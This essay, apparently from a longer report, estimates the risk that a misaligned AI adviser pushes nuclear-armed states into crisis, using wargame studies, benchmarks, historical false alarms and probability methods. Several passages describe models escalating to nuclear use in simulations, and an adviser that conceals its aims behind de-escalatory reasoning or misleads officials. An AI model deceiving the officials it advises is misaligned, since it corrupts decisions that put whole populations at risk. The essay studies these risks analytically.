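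The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

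Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and strategic nuclear war in three games. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. After an action at the nuclear level, which includes signals and threats as well as strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The 95% figure is the share of games with at least one action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher-ranked actions are threats against cities rather than attacks, so a game could count without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. Actions at or above a limited strike made up no more than about 11% of any one model's choices.

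Only one of the three strategic wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned that the enemy might launch a first strike within hours. The other two came from an accident rule, which Payne included to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Whenever a player took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the player whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below strategic war, in one of these games and a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below, in the other.

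Critics have objected that the rule only ever makes an action more aggressive. It also applies only at nuclear levels, where just nine steps separate the first signal from strategic war. Accidents happened on 46 turns, spread across 18 of the 21 games. Both accidental wars ended the game at once, before GPT-5.2 could explain or its opponent could hold back. Payne makes clear in his main text that GPT-5.2 did not choose strategic war, but he writes in several footnotes that it did, and he includes the accidental wars in his totals for each model.

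Payne used the rule to test whether the models would explain their accidents, since real accidents in a crisis can look like escalation. None did, even though they were prompted to consider it. But Payne set the accident rate, so the two accidental wars are not evidence of how often accidents turn a crisis into a war.

Payne also compared nine open-ended games with twelve that had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory would win. The table's win counts exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself. Action levels run from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic war, with limited nuclear use at 450.

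| Model | Wins and losses, open-ended | Wins and losses, deadline | Mean action level, open-ended | Mean action level, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. The other two models escalated to about the same average level in both kinds of game. All three strategic wars occurred in games with a deadline.

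This is weak evidence for the compression stage. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. One deadline scenario stated that survival required decisive nuclear action before the enemy struck, and another that "all options must be considered" to prevent national annihilation. None of the open-ended scenarios used such strong language. A deadline also fixed the turn on which a losing side would lose for good, which gave that side a reason to gamble, but it did not give the models less time to think or check information.

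The games also cannot measure how human leaders respond to AI advice, because the models made the decisions themselves. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also considers whether the human taboo on nuclear use is weaker than it looks, because every crisis we can study ended without nuclear use. To learn about the response stage, researchers would need to have experienced officials play the rival's leaders, with and without an AI adviser, and compare their decisions.

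### What models recommend when someone asks

Models' tendencies could still matter if the rival's officials consult them about how to reply. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation by asking eight models to recommend a course of action. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation. In those 76, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times.

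The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of their escalation answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so a difference in models cannot fully explain the contrast with Payne's 95%.

Part of the explanation is that small chances add up over a game, as they do when officials receive many false warnings. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If, for illustration, each of 30 decisions had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 45% of games would include at least one. The rules probably explain much of the rest, since Payne's models could win by escalating, whereas the benchmark had nothing to win.

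The recommendations were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across models, 31% of answers recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use when the model was advising North Korea, compared with 10% when it was advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues did not put the scenarios to human experts, so we cannot tell whether the models are more or less aggressive than the officials they would advise.

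Users can change these tendencies considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small open model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and lowering it from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. In a separate test with the temperature at 1, they told the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting. The score fell by 57%, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions.

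Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one model and ten runs of each version, and some escalation remained in all of them. The model also had no hidden aims, whereas a misaligned adviser might write a thoughtful paragraph about de-escalation and then recommend whatever serves its own aims. The result is still relevant to a rival using ordinary models, because careful use could make its response calmer and careless use could make it more aggressive. An estimator who doesn't know which models the rival uses, or how it uses them, has little reason to raise or lower the probability of a response.

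### Minutes to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Detecting the launch, checking the data and reaching the president use up part of that time. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. India and Pakistan are neighbours and have even less time. Zia Mian, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana concluded in *Early Warning in South Asia* (2003) that warning systems there would leave almost no time for deliberation.

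These short windows exist every day, so they count as compression only if leaders are also weighing nuclear use. Two false alarms show how the process can stop before leaders reach that point.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched missiles even if Petrov had reported an attack, because they would have waited for confirmation from radar. The compression stage did not occur in this case, because the leaders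 never had to consider a strike.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 got further, reaching President Boris Yeltsin. Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine but was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. Yeltsin activated the briefcase that would let him authorise a nuclear strike, and within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how seriously he considered a launch. If he did consider one, the decision was compressed even though relations were fairly good and none of the earlier stages had occurred.

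In both cases people found a reason to doubt the alarm within minutes, which supports a low probability of compression. But neither country was exchanging military moves with its rival at the time. The conditional probability applies only once such an exchange has begun, when an officer in Petrov's position would find a small attack easier to believe. The pilots at Volk Field, whose alarm came during a real crisis, believed it at once.

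AI could help or hinder the checking. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that AI could speed up the assessment of a possible attack by combining sensor readings with data from past launches. He thinks the danger of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. But the roundtable's participants warned that faster systems can make institutions more brittle if they leave less time for judgement, communication and correction.

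One panelist's point that delay can help de-escalation fits the Cuban crisis. Kennedy and his advisers deliberated in secret for almost a week before he announced the blockade. In a television interview that December, he said that if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours, he would probably have chosen less prudently. An early decision might well have been the air strike his military chiefs wanted.

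Leaders can wait if they expect enough of their weapons to survive an attack. Missile submarines usually provide that assurance because they are hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that AI may make hidden forces easier to locate, which would pressure a government to use its weapons before losing them. An estimator should therefore give compression a higher probability for a state with vulnerable forces and poor communication with its rival than for one with submarines at sea and a working hotline.

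A low value seems right for most pairs of states, because in several of the confrontations described above the two sides used force against each other without any clear sign that leaders weighed nuclear use in haste. The Cuban missile crisis is the clear exception. But the evidence is thin, because governments rarely reveal what their leaders considered in private. Bruce Riedel, who advised Clinton during the Kargil war, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for possible use. Pakistani officials have denied this.

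## How far success at one stage makes the next more likely

The running example's illustrative 0.36% is correct only if the five stages are independent. Two stages are positively correlated if success at one makes success at the other more likely, and negatively correlated if it makes success at the other less likely. A chain of five stages can contain both kinds of correlation.

One stage can directly change the conditions for the next. Trust, for example, removes the independent check that might have stopped a false alarm. Stages can also be correlated without influencing each other if they share a common cause, meaning a condition that affects all of them. Two neighbours' lawns, for instance, are often wet on the same morning because the same rain fell on both.

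### Shared conditions and shared ignorance

The AI's general capability is the most obvious common cause. A more capable adviser would probably earn trust sooner and would also make a more convincing case about a rival. If an AI has won the trust of senior officials, that is some evidence that it is capable, so an estimator should think it more likely to succeed at the assessment stage too.

Another common cause is a credulous leadership. Leaders who rarely ask where a briefing came from make both the trust and assessment stages more likely to succeed, and they may also be quick to see hostile intent in an ambiguous incident. This mostly links stages that depend on the same government, because one government's credulity is little evidence of how its rival will behave.

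Several offices may also use copies of one model, and a misreading in one office will then probably recur in the others. The rival's officials could make the same misreading if they use that model too.

These conditions are facts about the world, and they differ from one government or AI system to another. An estimator's own ignorance correlates the stages in the same way, even when nothing in the world varies. Suppose you have a coin that you know has either two heads or two tails, with an even chance of each. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 1/2 for each toss, but the probability of two heads in a row is also 1/2, not 1/4, because you learn which coin you have from the first toss, even though it doesn't affect the second.

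Similarly, nobody knows how readily experienced officials defer to a machine with a long and good record. Even if officials in every government defer to about the same degree, an estimator who learned that the trust stage had succeeded would have reason to think that they defer more than expected, and to raise the probability of the next stage. Flaws in the estimator's judgement also link the stages, because someone who has been too sceptical about trust has probably been too sceptical about the others.

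The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of cause, but the remedies differ. Better experiments would reduce the estimator's ignorance about officials in general, but they would not make credulous governments less credulous. In either case, the correlation exists only because the estimator is uncertain. An estimator who knew exactly how capable the AI was would learn nothing more about its capability from its success at winning trust.

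### A worked example with two levels of capability

We can add a common cause to the running example without changing its stand-alone probabilities. Suppose the AI has a 0.2 chance of being highly capable and a 0.8 chance of being less capable, and that the stages are independent once we know which it is. Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrations, not estimates.

| Stage | If highly capable | If less capable | Stand-alone probability |
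|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Assessment | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| Trigger | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Response | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.3 |
| Compression | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2 |

Each number in the last column is the weighted average of the two before it. For trust, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. An expert who considered each stage separately would therefore give the same five answers as before.

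The probability of the whole chain, however, is almost ten times higher than the original 0.36%. For a highly capable AI it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 17%. Multiplying the stage probabilities for a less capable one gives about 0.06%. Weighting these results by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 3.5%.

The chain rule gives the same answer as long as the estimator uses conditional probabilities. The next table follows 10,000 imaginary cases through the stages, of which 2,000 involve a highly capable AI and 8,000 a less capable one.

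| Stage just passed | Highly capable AIs left | Less capable AIs left | Conditional probability of the stage | Chance that the AI is highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 8,000 | – | 0.20 |
| Trust | 1,800 | 3,200 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Assessment | 1,440 | 560 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Trigger | 1,152 | 168 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Response | 691 | 38 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Compression | 346 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.99 |

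Each stage filters out a larger share of the less capable AIs than of the highly capable ones. After the trust stage, 1,800 of the 5,000 remaining AIs are highly capable, so the chance of high capability has risen from 0.2 to 0.36. The conditional probability of assessment is then 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.175 = 0.40, compared with 0.3 across all the AIs. After four successes, the chance of high capability is 0.95 and the conditional probability of compression is 0.48. Someone who still used 0.2 for compression would be treating an AI that had passed four stages like one picked at random. The claim that people update too little in this way is part of the debate over the multiple-stage fallacy.

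The overall estimate of 3.5% is a weighted average of 17% for one kind of AI and 0.06% for the other, so reliably finding out which kind a government has would change the estimate far more than small corrections to the stage probabilities would.

The tenfold increase also depends on how much the two kinds of AI differ. If the AI were equally likely to be slightly better or slightly worse than average, and this raised or lowered every stage's probability by a fifth, the chain's probability would be 0.51%, only about 40% above the figure for independent stages. A common cause has to make a large difference at several stages before it raises the chain's probability much.

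### Evidence that AI abilities rise together

The example assumes that an AI that is good at one stage is usually good at the others. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks, standard tests of AI models, where a model that does well at one kind of task tends to do well at others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how the same models rank on pairs of benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

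Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a shared factor behind benchmark scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first such sum accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark, as a measure of general capability would. The second accounted for much less, and separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that were better with images and advanced mathematics. The title calls this second factor "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

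Other analyses find an even stronger shared factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. He gives 40–60% as the typical figure for people taking a range of cognitive tests.

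These percentages probably overstate how closely abilities go together among models of the same age. Krakauer and Epoch AI both warn that old models are bad at almost everything and new ones good at almost everything, so a sample covering many years will show strong correlations whatever the reason for the progress. When Krakauer divided the models by period, the shared factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The second figure comes from just four models, so it is very weak evidence of a decline.

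The effect of release dates is less of a flaw for the nuclear scenario than it would be in a study of intelligence, because an estimator looking several years ahead doesn't know which generation of AI will be advising the government. A later generation will probably be better at most things, and that is enough to correlate the stages that depend on the AI's skill.

Some abilities seem partly separate from the shared factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found a common creativity factor that remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, scores on a visual reasoning test barely correlated (0.09) with models' average scores on other benchmarks, though at most ten models took that test.

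The reason for the shared factor also matters, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models have not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

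None of these benchmarks measures whether an AI can gain a minister's trust or change a government's view of a rival. In a deep world, we could expect those abilities to improve along with the rest, but in a contingent world they would improve only if somebody worked on them or on something close to them. Developers have commercial reasons to make models that give reliable analysis and explain it persuasively, so a positive correlation between trust and assessment is plausible in either world. The evidence is weaker for the trigger stage, which also depends on outside events, and there is almost no evidence for the last two stages.

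### Whether capability reaches the other state

Suppose the AI's capability affects only the first three stages, so response and compression keep their stand-alone probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. As before, 1,320 of the 10,000 imaginary cases pass the trigger stage. Of these, 1,320 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 79, pass the last two. The probability of the whole chain is then 0.79%, which is about twice the figure for independent stages instead of ten times. If capability also affected response, but not compression, the probability would be about 1.5%.

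The dispute over correlation is largely about whether an AI's capability affects the rival state's decisions. Someone who accepts that a more capable AI does better with its own government, but doubts that it sways the rival, should expect the full chain to be roughly twice as likely as the simple product of the stage probabilities. Anyone defending the tenfold figure has to explain why a more capable adviser in one capital would double the chance of a military reply from another.

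A more capable adviser could indirectly make a military reply from the rival more likely, if it made its own government more alarmed and the government therefore made a more forceful move. The rival reacts to that move, and the clashes between India and Pakistan suggest that some moves are much more likely than others to bring a military reply. But the first government's leaders still choose the move, and the rival chooses its reply using its own intelligence and advisers.

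Compression depends mainly on things the AI adviser doesn't control, such as missile flight times, but it may also depend directly on trust. A government that relies on one AI may have let its other ways of checking a warning decline, and so be less able to establish the facts in time. That would make compression more likely even if the AI were no more capable than average.

These connections justify raising the last two probabilities somewhat, but probably by much less than a doubling. With the illustrative inputs, a figure closer to 0.79% than to 3.5% therefore seems easier to defend. The higher figure would be more plausible if both states relied on the same model, because a single fault could then affect advice on both sides.

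### When success makes the next stage less likely

An estimator who looks only for positive correlations will overstate the risk. Alarming advice invites more scrutiny than routine advice. Officials may come to trust an AI that is right about trade figures and troop rotations, and stop checking those judgements, but still want a second source before they believe that a rival is preparing to attack. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments showed somewhat similar caution when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. If officials generally become more careful as the stakes rise, their trust in an AI on everyday matters is weaker evidence that they will trust it at the assessment stage than the two-capability example implies.

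Detection has a larger effect, because it can end the chain. An official who discovers that the adviser has been misleading the government will presumably question all its earlier advice, including the advice that led to the current alarm. The possibility of detection lowers the conditional probability of the next stage, so the chain rule calculation doesn't require an additional factor. Suppose that half of the governments that would otherwise have made a threatening move discovered the problem first. The conditional probability of the trigger stage would fall from 0.66 to 0.33, and if detection were equally likely for both kinds of AI, the probability of the whole chain would fall from 3.5% to about 1.75%.

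The effect on risk depends heavily on which systems the officials catch. If they caught every less capable AI at that point and none of the highly capable ones, the result would fall only from 3.50% to 3.46%, because nearly all the risk in the example comes from highly capable systems. Catching the systems early also helps. The government can simply drop its false assessment if it has not yet acted, but once the rival has replied with force, both sides have a real confrontation to deal with, and admitting that the first warning was false may not be enough to end it.

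High capability could also make a crisis less likely because of how the other state responds. If one nuclear-armed state can obtain a highly capable AI, its rival probably can too, and the rival's AI need not be misaligned. It might help officials see that a threatening move stems from a mistake and recommend asking for an explanation. Keay's argument that AI advice could increase stability also applies to the rival's advisers. However, capable advisers would not necessarily have a calming effect, since the models in Payne's simulated crises never chose a concession.

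Suppose that high capability raises the first three probabilities as before but halves the last two, to 0.15 for response and 0.1 for compression. To keep the stand-alone probabilities the same, the last two must then be 0.3375 and 0.225 for less capable AI. The chain now has a probability of 0.30%, slightly below the 0.36% for independent stages. The table compares the versions of the example, which all use the same five illustrative stand-alone probabilities.

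| Effect of high capability | Probability of all five stages |
|---|---|
| None, so the stages are independent | 0.36% |
| Raises all five stages | 3.5% |
| Raises the first four | 1.5% |
| Raises the first three | 0.79% |
| Raises the first three and halves the last two | 0.30% |

### What the stand-alone probabilities allow

Even larger and smaller results are possible. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out the highest and lowest possible probability that several events all happen when we know only the probability of each. These limits are called Fréchet bounds.

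The upper bound on the chain's probability is the probability of its least likely stage, because the chain succeeds only if every stage does. In the running example, that stage is compression, at 0.2. The chain would reach 0.2 if the other four stages succeeded whenever compression did.

The lower bound is the sum of the probabilities minus one less than the number of events, or zero if that result is negative. Here the five probabilities sum to 1.7, and 1.7 − 4 is negative, so the chain's probability could be zero. This would happen if, for example, only governments that did not trust their AI became wrongly alarmed. Those two stages would then never occur together, though each could keep its stand-alone probability.

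The five stand-alone probabilities are therefore compatible with any overall probability from 0 to 20%, though neither extreme is realistic. An estimator can narrow this range by making a claim about how the stages are correlated. For instance, if success at one stage never makes a later stage less likely, every conditional probability is at least as high as the stand-alone one, and the overall probability can't fall below 0.36%. Scrutiny and detection are reasons to doubt that claim, since an early success could lead to either and make later stages less likely. A figure above 20% would require different stand-alone probabilities, because correlation alone can't produce it.

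Positive correlation between events makes it more likely that all of them happen but less likely that at least one does. The second effect matters when an estimator adds alternative routes.

### Common causes in reactor safety

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s. They protect a reactor with redundant equipment, so that if one valve or pump fails, another can do its job. The failure of every safeguard corresponds to the success of every stage in the AI scenario. In both cases, multiplying the stand-alone probabilities may give a number that is far too small.

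Suppose that two valves can each shut off a pipe, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both valves fail 1 time in 10,000. But the valves may come from the same faulty batch, or the same technician may have adjusted both of them wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In 1975 Karl Fleming, who worked for the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a simple way to allow for it, now known as the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause which disables all the components together. If p is the failure probability of one valve, the probability that both fail is approximately

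βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 0.1, the chance that a shared cause disables both valves is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each valve also has a 0.009 chance of failing independently, and the chance that both do is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or 1 in 925, which is about eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent. A third valve of the same kind would barely help, because the 0.001 chance of a shared failure would remain.

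The same calculation applies to agencies that check an AI's warning. Suppose each of two agencies has a 0.2 chance of missing a false warning. If they work independently, both miss it 4% of the time. If half of each agency's misses come from a model they share (β = 0.5), both miss it 11% of the time (0.1 + 0.1²). A third agency that uses the same model reduces this only to about 10%, whereas a third independent agency would have reduced the original 4% to 0.8%.

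The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of a whole reactor is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No commercial reactor had yet suffered a core melt, so the study estimated the probability of one by splitting the possible accidents into component failures and combining their probabilities. Members of Congress criticised the study, and according to the NRC, Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, had misgivings about the executive summary in particular. In July 1977 the commission appointed a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work.

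In their review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the basic method but thought the study had handled common-cause failures inadequately. One example was its treatment of three neighbouring control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The study gave each rod a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a trillion. If one in every hundred failures of a rod involved all three, the chance would be one in a million. The study used the geometric mean of these two bounds, which is one in a billion.

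Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They saw no reason why the truth should lie midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the bounds would have been about 500 times higher. They also cited experience with the complete shutdown system, which inserts the rods in an emergency. A test at one German reactor had found its system out of action. NRC staff used this failure and 659 reactor-years of operation to calculate a failure probability four to five times the study's estimate.

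Lewis and colleagues prefer bounds to a single number when data are scarce and the theory is this uncertain, so long as the bounds are narrow enough to be useful. The Fréchet range of 0 to 20% is too wide to be useful. The versions of the AI example, which give 0.30% to 3.5%, are more informative because each rests on a stated assumption about what capability affects. Taking the midpoint of that range would repeat the study's mistake.

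A real accident had already shown how a single cause can defeat several safeguards. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. The builders had broken rules that required cables to be kept apart so that one fire would not disable redundant equipment. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure-relief valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The study treated the time of that last failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that it would have happened sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the four valves shared a supply of compressed air, which ran out because the operators had used the valves so often. Knowing this mechanism was more useful than fitting a probability distribution to the failure time.

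Browns Ferry is also an example of negative correlation. As the situation worsened, the staff improvised, repaired the valves and shut the reactor down safely. Lewis and colleagues thought that the study had probably underestimated this kind of adaptability, but that its treatment of common causes may have understated the danger. They could not tell which error was larger, so they could not say whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were sure that it had understated the uncertainty.

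According to a later NRC report, common causes often account for a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency at a reactor plant. Lewis and colleagues thought the best protection was to deal with the events that start these failures, including fires, floods and human error, most of which engineers could list in advance. Someone estimating the AI scenario can make a similar list. Some items, such as the AI's general capability, are hard to measure, but others are matters of record, including how many of a government's offices use the same model and whether any agency still assesses the rival without it.

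## Whether multiplying many stages understates the risk

Some critics think that people who apply the chain rule to a long series of stages nearly always choose probabilities that are too low, so their result is too low as well. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, called this error the multiple-stage fallacy. He objects that you can make almost any proposition look improbable, including ones that turn out to be true, by listing the stages it requires, giving each a probability, and multiplying them.

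Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style version of his argument, makes five criticisms. People multiply stand-alone probabilities where they need conditional ones. Even those who know to use conditional probabilities change their minds too little when they only imagine that the early stages have succeeded. People also treat optional stages as required. They give middling probabilities, which shrink the product as the number of stages grows. People who want a low answer are tempted to add stages.

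### Trump's six stages of doom

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the election site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver's forecast was about 2%.

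By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. Giving him a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable the previous August. He thinks Silver's mistake was assuming that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have no better than an even chance at each of the last two.

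Trump's eventual victory is weak evidence against the 2%, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, although bettors in March knew much more than the fact that Trump had passed four stages. Correcting this one mistake would still have left Trump unlikely to win. If the last two stages had a combined chance of 75% and the first four stayed at 50% each, the forecast would have been 4.7%, three times as high.

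Silver was also slow to react to Trump's real successes. According to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, he raised his estimate to about 5% in September. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he later put the odds above zero but "(considerably) less than 20 percent". It also reports that in December he added a note to his original post about the hurdles Trump still faced. After the race he wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". A rival forecaster argues in Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* that it was possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016.

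### Learning from a success that has not happened

Some of the method's defenders answer the charge about stand-alone probabilities by pointing out that the chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong result must come from somewhere else, usually from a failure to condition properly on the earlier stages. They jokingly call the mistaken belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". Yudkowsky would agree with their diagnosis, which is the first item on his own list. But he also calls the approach a "doomed methodology" that nobody should use, and that doesn't follow from people often using it badly.

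A simple model shows how large the conditioning error can be. Suppose we know nothing about how strong a candidate is, so that every pass rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and suppose the candidate has the same pass rate at all six stages. Before the race begins, the chance of passing any particular stage is 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But each success is evidence of a high pass rate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that after n successes in a row, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The six conditional probabilities are therefore

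1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7

and their product is 1/7, or 14%. This is nine times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying the stand-alone probabilities. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two stages is 5/6 × 6/7, or 71%, which is close to the 75% in the betting markets. The match is partly luck, since Silver had many earlier primaries to learn from and was far from total ignorance. Still, someone can be right that each stage is an even bet in advance and be badly wrong about the product.

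The objection that people update too little on imagined success is harder to answer. You can easily suppose that Trump wins New Hampshire without changing your other beliefs about Republican voters, but a real win would force you to ask what you had misunderstood. Yudkowsky suggests that we fail to realise how much we would need to change our views after such a surprise.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) replied to both charges because Yudkowsky had used one of his blog posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive someone whose body or brain had been frozen after death. Kaufman pointed out that a footnote in the post made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only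 the cases in which society had not collapsed first. He had also considered what success would imply. If a frozen brain were ever ready to be simulated on a computer, computers would probably be cheap and powerful by then, so he gave a low probability to the cost being too high.

Kaufman conceded that this kind of imagining is really hard, and said the difficulty was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thought Yudkowsky's two examples were too few to condemn a method that businesses use all the time. To predict how many people will buy its product, a company estimates a conversion funnel, the share of people who get from each step to the next, from seeing an advertisement to paying. He said these estimates do much better than guessing the final share directly.

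That comparison supports his case less than it seems to. A company can calculate the conditional probability from how many visitors reached the payment page and how many of those paid, so it doesn't have to imagine anything, but there are no such counts for governments that have trusted an AI and then become wrongly alarmed. The nuclear record can help with a separate question, which is whether breaking a problem into parts makes people more accurate when they lack such data.

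### Stages that turn out to be optional

Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid a fight at the party convention, so the sixth stage never took place. A forecast that multiplies in the chance of winning that fight is too low, because it leaves out the cases where no fight is needed.

Yudkowsky seems to have given this charge less weight than the others in Silver's case. In his original post, which Kaufman quotes, he wrote that missed alternatives did not appear to have played a critical role in the forecast. Kaufman denied that he had missed any in his own estimate. The main alternative to scanning a frozen brain was physically reviving the body, and he put the chance of that below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He thought other routes, such as being copied in another universe, were even less likely.

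So whether multiplying many stages understates the risk depends on the subject. For each stage, an estimator has to ask whether the outcome could happen without it, and roughly how often it would.

### Middling answers and extra stages

People asked for a probability tend to avoid the ends of the scale. With one or two stages this does little harm, but the effect grows quickly. Suppose an estimator divides each of the five stages of the nuclear chain into three sub-steps, making 15 in all. Trust, for example, might require that analysts adopt the AI, that they come to rely on it, and that their work reaches senior officials without an independent check. These numbers are again illustrations:

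| Conditional probability at every step | Product of 5 stages | Product of 15 sub-steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% |

Both 0.7 and 0.9 can mean "probably", and few people could explain why a given sub-step should get one rather than the other. But using 0.9 instead of 0.7 for each of 15 sub-steps makes the final probability more than 40 times higher.

The top row also shows how dividing a stage can change an answer that should stay the same. If a stage has a probability of 0.7, the probabilities of its three sub-steps must multiply to 0.7, so they must average about 0.89. An estimator who gives 0.7 for the whole stage and 0.7 for each sub-step is being inconsistent, because three sub-steps at 0.7 multiply to only 0.34. With more steps, the required probabilities start to look overconfident. If an event with a 90% chance is divided into 24 equally likely steps,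 each step needs a probability of 99.6%. Someone who cautiously answers 95% for each step will conclude that the event has a 29% chance.

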